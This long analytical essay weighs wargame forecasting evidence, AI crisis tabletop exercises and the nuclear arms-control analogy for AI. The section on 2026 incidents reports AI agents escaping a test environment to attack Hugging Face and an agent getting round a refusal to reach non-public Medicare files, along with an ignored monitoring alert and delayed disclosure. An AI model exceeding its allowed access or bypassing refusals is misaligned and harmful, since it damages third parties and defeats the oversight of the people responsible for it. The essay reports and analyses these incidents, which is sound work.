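A single role-play was wrong more than a third of the time. Repetition helped a great deal, because most groups reached the real decision in five of the six conflicts. The exception was the artists' protest, where four of 14 groups did and another nine came close. Anyone who wants a forecast from an exercise should run it a dozen times and count the results.

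Later work mostly supports Green. *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), a comment on the study, argued that its design had if anything favoured the game theorists. Where people with conflicting roles interacted, role-play was right 61 per cent of the time and game theory 28 per cent. Green's averages are the same if the drug company case, in which nobody played the customers, is left out. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) used eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research. Role-play was right 62 per cent of the time and the game theorists 31 per cent, which was no better than students using unaided judgement. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, adds that forecasters who reasoned systematically from similar past conflicts were right 45 per cent of the time. Expertise did not seem to affect accuracy.

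The conflicts in the 2002 study were very different from an AI crisis. Most of the six were about pay, money or business, and none was international. A student has some idea of how a pay dispute goes and can act accordingly, but nobody has similar knowledge of an escaped AI model. The role-players also had a list containing the right answer, and no one could write such a list for a crisis that has not happened.

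Green's results do offer some support for the Day After format. In both the steel company and drug company cases, one organisation's leaders made a decision together, much as a Principals Committee does, and role-play was far more accurate than unaided judgement. A mock committee might therefore be a reasonable guide to what a real one would recommend, if its briefing resembled the real committee's. It cannot show what would happen after that, because the organisers script those events.

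People may also ignore a good forecast. Green gives the example of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company whose executives role-played how rival generators would behave in a new market. The result differed so much from their expectations that they disregarded it, as McNamara had disregarded the SIGMA games on Vietnam. One of the company's managers later said that the exercise had foretold the future, "as we were to find out to our cost".

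### Realism and prediction

Political scientists have been trying to make wargames a more rigorous research method. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that wargames help researchers study rare events, on which there is little other evidence. Their argument depends on ecological validity, which is how closely behaviour under test conditions resembles behaviour in the real world. They expect wargames to have more of it than surveys because wargames immerse their players, who are often experienced officials, make them deal with one another, and confront them with the results of their own decisions. Scripted tabletop exercises mostly lack this last advantage.

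Even so, they advise designers to aim for "realism, not prediction", and to use games to explain why people make certain choices. Rachel Tecott of the US Naval War College finds this too modest. In *Article Review 157* (2022), she asks why anyone would want realistic conditions except to learn how people would behave in reality. If a well-designed game, repeated many times, identifies what causes a decision, it should improve at least probabilistic forecasts of that decision.

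Tecott seems right about this, and Green's figures support her. But the advice about reasons is still useful for reading an AI exercise. The most informative result of Robot Insurgency is the connection between whom players blamed and what they wanted to do, since it might hold in crises very different from the scenario. A count of the groups that favoured confronting China would depend heavily on their briefing.

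*Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), a short Hoover Institution guide for policymakers, lists five criteria for a good analytical game: players find it believable and enjoyable, they resemble the people who would make the real decisions, there are enough players and runs, the design controls bias in the scenario and rules, and the records explain players' reasons. Intelligence Rising does well on the number of runs and, by its facilitators' account, on engagement, but poorly on the rest. Its designers might fairly answer that they built it mainly to teach. Tecott points out that a game meant to leave players with a healthy fear of escalation will differ from one meant to measure escalation.

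### Objections, and how far they can be answered

Critics often complain that whoever writes an exercise's scenario has already decided the result. This was largely true of the US Army's exercise with technology companies. Umpires can also decide the result. Tecott says they work under time pressure and out of sight, and sometimes push a game in the direction they want without admitting it.

The best answer is to run controlled experiments, which an article in Lawfare recommends. Some groups play one version of the exercise, and others play a version that differs in one respect. Sullivan's officials, for example, could have played half their games without chip export controls. Such an experiment shows the effect of the change only in that scenario, so designers would also need to vary the scenario, as the SIGMA series did.

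Self-selection is harder to deal with. People who volunteer for a game about AI catastrophe probably worry about it more than their colleagues do. Green's work is partly reassuring, since students did well in the roles of managers and union leaders. But he mostly recruited them by convenience, from lectures and sometimes for pay, so his results are weak evidence about players who come because they already hold strong views. Rank may matter too, as it did in the Cold War games that Pauly studied. An organiser could reduce self-selection by inviting officials by post, including those who think the subject overblown.

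Players also face no real consequences for their decisions. Tecott thinks it is a leap to assume that they behave like leaders who might be about to cause millions of deaths. Green's students had nothing at stake either and still matched real decisions fairly often, but those decisions did not involve deaths on that scale. It is also unclear whether players would be more or less careful than real leaders. Players might gamble because nobody will die, but most of the senior players in Pauly's games still chose not to use nuclear weapons. Real leaders might have gone four nights without sleep, which could make them either more careful or less.

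Funding is another possible source of bias. Intelligence Rising, like RAND's AGI series, has had support from donors concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. One of them, the Long Term Future Fund, paid for the early work on the study, and clients paid for about half of the games. The Lawfare article warns that in the worst case a sponsor could steer a game towards a result that justifies its own programme, and the Hoover guide says that organisations have changed rules and leaked results when it suited them. Sponsors do not always get the result they want, though. The Pentagon ran SIGMA, and several of its leaders hated the result. Still, the results of AI exercises would be more convincing if a team with different funders and opinions ran the same scenarios, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves want other teams to develop games and compare the lessons.

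### Lawson and thirty years of cyber-doom

In October 2026 Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack on banking, the internet, power or water. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, in Tom's Hardware, relays the report and its claim that many in the industry expected such an event within six to 12 months. The exercises also covered how to educate Congress afterwards. OpenAI told Axios that its scenarios "are not treated as inevitable" and help it prepare for a range of circumstances.

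In *The Day After 2*, Sean Lawson (2026), who writes the newsletter AI with Footnotes, replied that Washington had heard such warnings before. He traces the genre from the 1983 television film *The Day After* through RAND's cyber exercises of the 1990s to a long series of simulations and docudramas about digital collapse. In the usual script, he says, catastrophe is certain, the public will panic, and only the disaster or fear of it will make Washington act. Journalists then report the scenario as if it were evidence of the threat. Lawson regards such exercises as a kind of marketing aimed at members of Congress, for the benefit of whoever runs them.

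Lawson has a good example in RAND's scenario of the mid-1990s, in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. The United States is now at war with Iran, and Lawson says that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. The contrast shows how little a scenario can tell us about the likelihood of the events in it, though one war does not refute thirty years of exercises, and RAND did not present the scenario as a forecast. The players in 1995 did not examine whether Iran could carry out the attacks, because that was a premise of the script.

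Lawson's argument is strongest against people who cite an exercise as proof that disaster is coming, and weaker against using exercises to find gaps. The government may really have no plan, even if a company has selfish reasons for saying so. Lawson accepts that planning is indispensable, and he notes political scientists' efforts to make wargames more systematic. The incidents of 2026 also somewhat weaken one part of his comparison, because by the time he wrote, AI agents had already broken into other people's computers without being told to.

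### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most accounts date the attack to 11–13 July, but Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face says it started on 9 July. Hugging Face stopped the agents and disclosed the attack on 16 July. It also went to law enforcement but did not know whom to accuse, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

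In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison reports that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI itself had been affected by the attack. It did not realise that the attackers were its own agents until 20 July, when the two companies compared details.

The Australian case took far longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around a refusal and gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents tabled in parliament, shows that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later. The news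 took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency sessions correctly predicted that it would be hard to tell who was behind an attack. The sessions took place more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, which did not know for several days who had attacked it. Some players also predicted that defenders would need AI, and Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model to help end the attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. These successes are less impressive than they look. Difficulty identifying the attacker is a safe prediction about almost any cyberattack, and players in RAND's 1995 exercises were already struggling to work out who was behind a network failure.

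The players were less successful with the details. None of their three suspects quite fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which acted without orders while OpenAI, an American company, was testing them. OpenAI identified the agents through its own investigation. At that stage, good records and a prompt call from OpenAI would have been more useful than the government tracing capability the players requested. The players came close to recognizing this when they asked to know who owned an agent and whether an attack was deliberate or accidental.

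In RAND's European sessions, officials depended on a developer's own account of its model, which was closer to the Australian case. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

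The Day After exercises begin with a full intelligence briefing that tells the committee an attack has happened. This assumes that somebody has already noticed the attack and passed the news upwards, so players are unlikely to discover that they would never have received the briefing. In Australia, nobody in government noticed the breach, and the news was then held up on its way through government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

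Something similar happened inside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious behaviour by its agents, and the staff on call decided the test did not have to stop. Cibralic and colleagues address this problem by proposing that developers create a formal way to escalate warnings, but the scenarios set in an imaginary cabinet begin long after an engineer has made such a decision. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the independent reviewers, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7–13 July, a period that began ten days after the alert.

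The incidents support RAND's premise that governments make AI policy in response to incidents, but they don't confirm the catastrophes in the scenarios. After an OpenAI agent hacked a Medicare web portal, Australia set up a taskforce and began to consider making companies report such breaches, a requirement OpenAI would support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Robot Insurgency begins with 26 deaths in Los Angeles, whereas OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

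A small operational drill would have been the best way to find Australia's weakness in advance. Someone could have sent a realistic warning to the public inbox at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, the time OpenAI's email arrived, and timed how long it took to reach the prime minister's office.

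## The argument that AI should be controlled as nuclear technology was

Players in the exercises chose nuclear-style measures under the pressure of an invented crisis. Politicians, company executives and researchers have called for such measures outside any exercise, and their reasoning usually has four steps:

1. AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war.
2. Governments prevented a nuclear catastrophe by deliberately controlling the technology.
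3. AI resembles nuclear technology in the respects that made control work.
4. Similar control of AI is therefore feasible and worth its cost.

This is an argument from analogy, so true premises would make its conclusion more likely but not certain. How much more likely depends on the kind of control proposed, but some doubts apply to every kind. The danger from AI might not be real, something other than control might have prevented nuclear war, and AI might have too many ordinary uses for anyone to control it.

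### Who makes the argument

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) is the best-known version of the analogy. In it, the company's founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. They proposed an international authority that could inspect the systems of any project above a threshold of capability or compute, require audits and restrict how widely the systems were released. Smaller projects would need no licence. Companies could follow such rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then enforce them.

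António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In February 2026, Altman was still saying that the world may need "something like the IAEA", the Independent on Saturday (2026) reported.

The founders also argued in 2023 that it would be very hard to stop superintelligence altogether. They said that building it gets cheaper every year and more people are trying, so stopping them would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. Falling costs are a problem for their own proposal too, because an inspectorate would have to find every project above the threshold, and more projects could afford to reach it each year.

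In January 2025, three days before he left office as national security advisor, Jake Sullivan told the reporters of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that President Trump should try to agree on a global AI framework with Xi Jinping. The article adds "much like the world did with nuclear weapons", but this is the reporters' paraphrase, and the comparison may be theirs rather than Sullivan's.

A year later Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, wrote that the analogy with nuclear arms control "has some merit", because the superpowers managed to limit a dangerous technology even at the height of the Cold War. He gave five differences. AI is harder to verify, its civilian and military uses are harder to separate, and it brings threats from terrorists and from misaligned AI as well as from states. Private companies develop it, at least in the United States, and nobody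 knows how far its capabilities will go. He called for regular, senior-level diplomacy, and cited as a success a one-sentence statement that took more than a year to negotiate. In it, Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, goes much further. "Winning an AI war is like winning a nuclear war," he said in an interview on 20 September 2026 (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). He wants an agreement with Beijing that bans recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. International monitors would check whether data centres were training models or only running them. He compared this to an arms control agreement and cited Ronald Reagan's advice to trust and verify. In *US and China can't afford an AI arms race*, Khanna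 (2026) expanded the proposal into a treaty with five pillars, including a global pause on superintelligence and kill switches for all advanced models.

In the same interview Khanna cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for the view that regulators can treat AI like nuclear energy, electricity and aviation. This compares AI to safety regulation rather than arms control. Reactor inspectors check whether a plant is safe, which its owner usually wants to know too. Arms inspectors have to find out whether the owner is lying, so a country could have a good safety regulator for AI and still not know what its rival was building.

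Khanna has also asked three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, whether they would accept inspections by a non-governmental body under a treaty. They had not answered an earlier letter. According to VirasoroVirtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China* (2026), he admits that a treaty is unlikely soon and for now proposes a working group of American and Chinese experts.

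Employees of the AI companies made a smaller request. On 28 July 2026 they published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories argued that no company could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording.

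The New York Times reporters Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, called the letter a "deliberate echo" of the one Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. The signatories wanted the industry to have the means to slow down in case that became necessary, though the reporters described the letter as a call to slow down. The comparison with Einstein is a little odd, because he urged Roosevelt to speed up American research since Germany might build a bomb first. His position was closer to the White House's present position on AI than to the signatories'.

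In testimony to the House committee on China, Beall (2025) compared the race for superintelligence to the Cuban missile crisis and said it could not be won, "only survived". He thought a deal with Beijing might be possible if someone could work out how to verify it. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby has called for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

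### A danger that is still a forecast

The United States tested a nuclear weapon in July 1945 and used two more to destroy cities in August. When it proposed international ownership of nuclear materials in the Baruch Plan the following year, other governments had already seen what these weapons could do and did not need to forecast it.

The evidence is much weaker for AI. In 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without orders, but the known damage was modest. Persuasion's essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model got into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. He was presumably describing a test. This is alarming evidence of what a model can do to computers, but it falls far short of showing that one could cause mass death.

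People who warn of mass death from AI have to rely on judgement. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10 per cent. Sanger and Volz, who report his estimate, say nobody can know whether it is right.

Trump is unpersuaded. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any," and added that his concern was what would happen if the United States did not "win AI". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, dismissed one researcher's public warning as a media operation meant to scare people into accepting regulation. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, blamed the cybersecurity industry for the latest fears. According to Sanger and Volz, many computer scientists also think the warnings are exaggerated.

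A serious argument against slowing down is that it would do definite harm in exchange for uncertain protection, if the catastrophe is speculative and losing ground to China is a real prospect. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, said that Washington must not "put a throttle on our innovators", according to Yeni Şafak's *US envoy warns against AI 'throttle' amid China rivalry*. But this argument also depends on a forecast that the country with the second-best AI would be in a very bad position. Nobody has demonstrated this, and RAND's players in Two Moonshots could not agree on it.

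The administration has acknowledged some dangers too. Trump signed an order creating a voluntary 30-day safety review for new frontier models, though the review exempts open-weight models. Waltz endorsed narrow guardrails with China on matters such as nuclear weapons systems and human oversight of military command. After the two presidents met in September, their governments agreed to begin a dialogue on AI risks. Khanna called this constructive but nowhere near enough. Prescott (2026) was harsher, writing in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that people might come to remember the summit as "a fatal blunder".

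Governments can act on forecasts, as they did several times in nuclear history. Roosevelt acted on Einstein's forecast by setting out to build the atomic bomb. In 1949 the US government's scientific advisers recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, which existed only on paper. President Truman went ahead, the United States tested one in 1952, and the Soviet Union soon had its own. Pre-emptive restraint worked better when governments did not much want what they were giving up. In 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit before either had stationed any there.

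Khanna's proposed ban looks more like the hydrogen bomb case. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports him as saying that nobody can yet build the self-improving AI he wants to prohibit, and that governments should act before anyone can. But developers want to build it. The signatories of the July letter, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wrote that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

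Another argument is that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies action. Sanger and Volz recall the "1 percent doctrine" of Vice President Dick Cheney, who held after the September 2001 attacks that the government had to act on even a remote risk of nuclear terrorism. Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University told them that when a technology improves exponentially, one can only respond "too early or too late".

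Critics blame Cheney's reasoning for the 2003 invasion of Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. The lesson is probably that the proof required before acting should depend on how much harm acting on a false alarm would do. Developing the means to slow AI down, as the July signatories asked, would waste some money if the danger proved imaginary. A global pause would cost far more, so its advocates need better evidence than anyone has yet produced.

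### Control, deterrence or luck

*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) credits the post-war nuclear order with three achievements: few countries acquired nuclear weapons, nuclear powers fought no direct wars with each other, and nobody has used the weapons in war since 1945. The claim about wars is too strong, because India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for several days in May 2025, and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan.

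The essay's very broad list of what made up this order includes the NPT, arms limits and export controls, but also NATO, early-warning systems and the American promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons. If all of these worked together, their success is a poor argument for copying any one of them alone. Inspectors and export controls mostly affect which countries get the bomb, rather than whether countries that already have it use it.

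Nine states now have nuclear weapons, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 there might be by the 1970s. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not explain why the number stayed lower. There were five recognised nuclear states when countries ratified the treaty, and four more have acquired the bomb since. Most American allies held back because they trusted the United States to defend them. Israel was less sure of American support and built its own arsenal, and the treaty did not deter North Korea or Pakistan.

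This count slightly understates the NPT's success, because historians generally think Israel had a usable weapon by 1967, before the treaty existed. The effect of American protection is also hard to separate from that of the treaty, since a country that relies on an ally's bomb has more reason to go without its own if its neighbours have promised to do the same. Still, the Free Beacon's explanation is plausible, and if it is even half right, it weakens the analogy. An American promise to defend South Korea removes much of the country's reason to build a bomb, but it would still have reason to build a frontier model, which would also be useful in hospitals and shipyards.

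The absence of nuclear war is even harder to attribute to treaties. In the Cold War games that Pauly studied, officials who declined to use nuclear weapons most often mentioned retaliation or escalation, which is evidence for deterrence.

Luck is another possible explanation for the absence of nuclear war, and the historical record cannot rule it out. The United States and the Soviet Union (Russia since 1991) have both had the bomb since 1949, or for 77 years as of 2026. If the chance of nuclear war was 1 per cent in each of those years, the chance of avoiding it for all 77 was about 46 per cent. If the annual risk was ten times smaller, the chance of avoiding it was about 93 per cent. So the long peace is only twice as likely in the much safer world, and we could easily be living in the dangerous one. The long peace does count against very high risks, because at 3 per cent a year the chance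 of 77 years without nuclear war would be about 10 per cent.

Near misses provide more information than the number of years without nuclear war, but people disagree about what they show. Some see the false alarm of 1979 as evidence that the warning system's checks worked, while others emphasize that the system reported a Soviet attack that wasn't happening.

Some of the nuclear controls have lapsed. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. It expired on 5 February 2026, and Russia had already backed out of its inspections, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 13*. The Star's *China 'has to be involved' in new nuclear arms control talks* (2026) reported that it was the last binding agreement on nuclear arms control. In May the five-yearly review of the NPT ended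 without consensus, although its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that anyone can adapt the Cold War model to three nuclear rivals now that China is building up its forces.

None of this proves that the controls failed while they were in force. The NPT is still in force, having survived two earlier reviews that also ended without agreement. The more useful lesson for AI is that arms control lasts only as long as the main parties want it. New START lapsed because of the war in Ukraine and American worries about China, even though the United States and Russia had decades of practice at counting each other's missiles. An AI treaty would have to survive similar disputes from the start.

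Some opponents of AI arms control think that past treaties restrained only the honest side. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defence think tank, argues that Beijing wants an AI treaty so that it can cheat while American companies obey the law. It says Germany did the same after the Treaty of Versailles, as did the Soviet Union in the Cold War. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) also oppose AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs Khanna's committee, also doubts that China would keep an agreement.

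The fear of cheating has some basis. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. But that ban had no inspections, so the example supports Khanna's demand for verification at least as well as it supports having no treaty. Beijing's eagerness to sign is also doubtful. On the morning of the September summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence exactly where it was, and that China's position was the same.

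### A technology with ordinary uses

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is a general-purpose technology, and a great many people already use it at work. Like electricity, it is useful in nearly every industry, and people keep finding new uses for it. Kyle Chan, in testimony published by Brookings (2026), said that Chinese policymakers think of AI this way and that their goal is to spread it through the whole economy, not to build AGI. A government that controlled AI as tightly as plutonium would give up most of the benefits along with the danger.

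This objection applies to every version of the analogy, because anything is harder to control when it is in use everywhere. It is one of the five differences Sullivan lists between nuclear technology and AI. He sees "a fairly straightforward line" between peaceful nuclear power and nuclear weapons, whereas a single AI model can both advance science and help somebody kill.

One reply is that nuclear technology also has many civilian uses. It produces electricity and medical isotopes, and the NPT promises access to peaceful uses to members that forgo nuclear weapons. Governments concentrated on controlling the few materials and processes needed to make a bomb and were much less strict about the rest, so they could restrict weapons without banning nuclear physics.

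The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is also less clear than Sullivan suggests. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and weapons usually need about 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. By the time uranium is ready for a reactor, most of the work of making it suitable for a bomb is done. This is why governments argued for years about Iran's enrichment plants, and why the United States and Israel eventually tried to destroy them.

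So the question is whether AI has anything like highly enriched uranium, a dangerous part that governments could restrict while leaving the rest alone. Some proponents of control have suggested candidates. In 2023, OpenAI's founders proposed a threshold of capability or compute. Khanna would prohibit recursive self-improvement. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the process of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check.

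A threshold would block more useful technology in AI than it did with uranium. Power companies have almost no use for 90 per cent enriched uranium, so they lose very little when governments forbid it. The AI models above a threshold would be the most capable ones, which customers and scientists most want. The threshold would also become outdated, because cheaper models now have most of the abilities that made a model exceptional two years ago, whereas a bomb still needs uranium as highly enriched as it did in 1945.

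Banning an activity avoids some of this drawback, but the ban has to define the activity. Khanna describes recursive self-improvement as AI "that isn't being trained anymore by human beings". Under that description, a company could claim to be complying if its AI did nearly all the research and an engineer approved each step. Inspectors would have to judge how much the engineer contributed, which is much harder than measuring the enrichment of a uranium sample.

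AI's wide range of uses therefore makes nuclear-style control more expensive and less precise, but does not rule it out. The general-purpose objection is strongest against proposals to control all AI, which few of the proponents make. The range of uses might even help with a narrow agreement, because if Chan is right about what Beijing wants, China could accept a limit on the most advanced systems and still pursue most of its plans.

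### How to use a doubtful analogy

An analogy misleads when people carry over incidental features of the older case. A country either has a working bomb or does not, so it made sense to ask who would build one first. There may be no comparable moment for AI, because AGI has no agreed definition. People who cite nuclear arms control as a model may also be assuming that they have decades. Sullivan notes that it took years to devise and decades of diplomacy to maintain.

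The comparison with the Cold War can also be misleading about the rival. Waltz pointed out that the United States has never been as economically intertwined with an adversary as it is with China. He concluded that the situation is more complex than the Cold War, but may also give each country more leverage over the other and more to lose from a breakdown.

Using several analogies is one protection against being misled by any single one. Systematic comparison with similar past cases also helped Green's forecasters. For AI, the comparisons might include aviation, which Khanna mentions, and synthetic biology, which OpenAI's founders mentioned alongside nuclear energy. The Carnegie Endowment expects several overlapping institutions for AI rather than a single agency, which would make sense if each analogy fits a different part of the problem.

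Even a poor fit can produce good questions, because the nuclear regime had to solve practical problems that any regime for AI would face as well:

- Which ingredient is both necessary for the dangerous version and difficult to make in secret?
- What do countries receive in return for giving something up? The NPT offered help with peaceful nuclear technology, and an AI treaty might have to offer access to chips or models.
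- What would both sides recognise as a violation? A nuclear test shakes the ground, and seismometers in other countries can record it. A training run might leave no comparable sign.
- Who has to consent? Washington and Moscow could sign for their own arsenals, but private companies own most frontier models.

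## Government ownership, secrecy and export denial

For four years after 1945, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It tried to preserve that monopoly by owning everything needed to make the weapons, keeping how they worked secret and denying other countries the materials. People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI", or for a ban on selling advanced chips to China, want to apply parts of this policy to AI.

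### How the American monopoly worked, and how it ended

The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb programme, known as the Manhattan Project, in 1942. The programme spent about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were helping to make. Private companies did much of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government paid for the plants, owned them and was the only customer. More than four-fifths of the money went on Hanford and on Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where other plants enriched uranium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, cost little by comparison.

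The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned these wartime arrangements into peacetime law and put a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge. The commission owned all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that produced it. Information about making weapons or fissile material was secret from the moment it was created, without any official having to classify it, a status lawyers call "born secret". The Act also stopped the United States from sharing this information with allies, including Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Britain went on to test its own bomb in 1952.

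The American monopoly lasted until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. A few weeks earlier, the CIA had estimated that the most likely date was mid-1953. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Soviet physicists would have built a bomb without it, so secrecy could only delay them.

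Denying the Soviet Union uranium did not work for long either. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to buy up the world's high-grade ore, but uranium was common, and the Soviet Union found enough in Central Asia and Eastern Europe. Building reactors and processing plants, which took years and a vast amount of labour, was a bigger obstacle than getting the ore or the knowledge.

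At home, the government soon gave up part of its monopoly but kept full control of weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run power reactors under licence, and a 1964 law let them own the fuel.

The United States could keep technology from the Soviet bloc only if other suppliers also refused to sell it. From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their refusals through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, an informal body in Paris that eventually included Japan and most of NATO. CoCom kept lists of nuclear equipment, weapons, and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. A member needed the others' agreement to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc. Members often argued about the lists because European companies wanted the trade. CoCom also had no power to punish anyone who cheated. In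 the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company used false paperwork to supply the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling machines, which US officials blamed for quieter Soviet submarines. CoCom closed in 1994.

### Private companies build AI for sale

Frontier AI differs from the nuclear weapons programme in almost every respect that made a state monopoly possible:

| | US nuclear weapons after 1946 | Frontier AI in the United States |
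|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Mostly investors and customers |
| Who owns the product? | The government | The developer, though anyone can copy an open-weight model |
| Who employs the experts? | Government laboratories and their contractors | Mostly private companies |
| Who needs a security clearance? | Everyone with access to the secrets | Mainly people doing classified government work |
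| Where is the knowledge? | In classified files | In public papers and code, apart from companies' trade secrets |

The decisive difference between nuclear technology and AI is commercial. As Tina Nguyen pointed out in The Verge, the government funded nuclear research mainly for national defence, while companies fund AI research mainly to make money. Nobody outside the government had any use for an atomic bomb, so DuPont's other customers lost nothing when the government kept the product. AI companies, by contrast, sell to millions of people and businesses as well as to governments.

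A government has less power over an AI developer as a customer than it would as the owner. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was unresolved in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Pentagon could refuse to buy from Anthropic, but the company kept building models for other customers.

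Private ownership makes nationalisation harder but not impossible. The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 because Congress had not authorised it, which implies that Congress could authorise a takeover. After a takeover, the company's most valuable employees could still resign. If the government stopped selling the company's models, taxpayers would have to replace the revenue and investment that pay for the next model. If it kept selling them, it would have customers around the world, including foreign governments with good reason to worry that it was reading their queries.

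The 1946 Act's secrecy rules would be even harder to copy. Researchers in many countries already know how to build large AI models, and Chinese developers publish the weights of theirs. Even for nuclear weapons, the born-secret rule was hard to enforce. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. A government could more realistically protect a few things that are not yet public, such as the weights of the newest models and the methods used to train them. The companies would need much better security, but the government would not have to own them.

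### A Manhattan Project for AI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because private companies would be unable to keep their secrets from China. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It wanted Congress to authorise multi-year government contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI projects priority for scarce supplies. So the commission proposed to fund private companies, as the government had once funded DuPont, but did not say the government should own the result.

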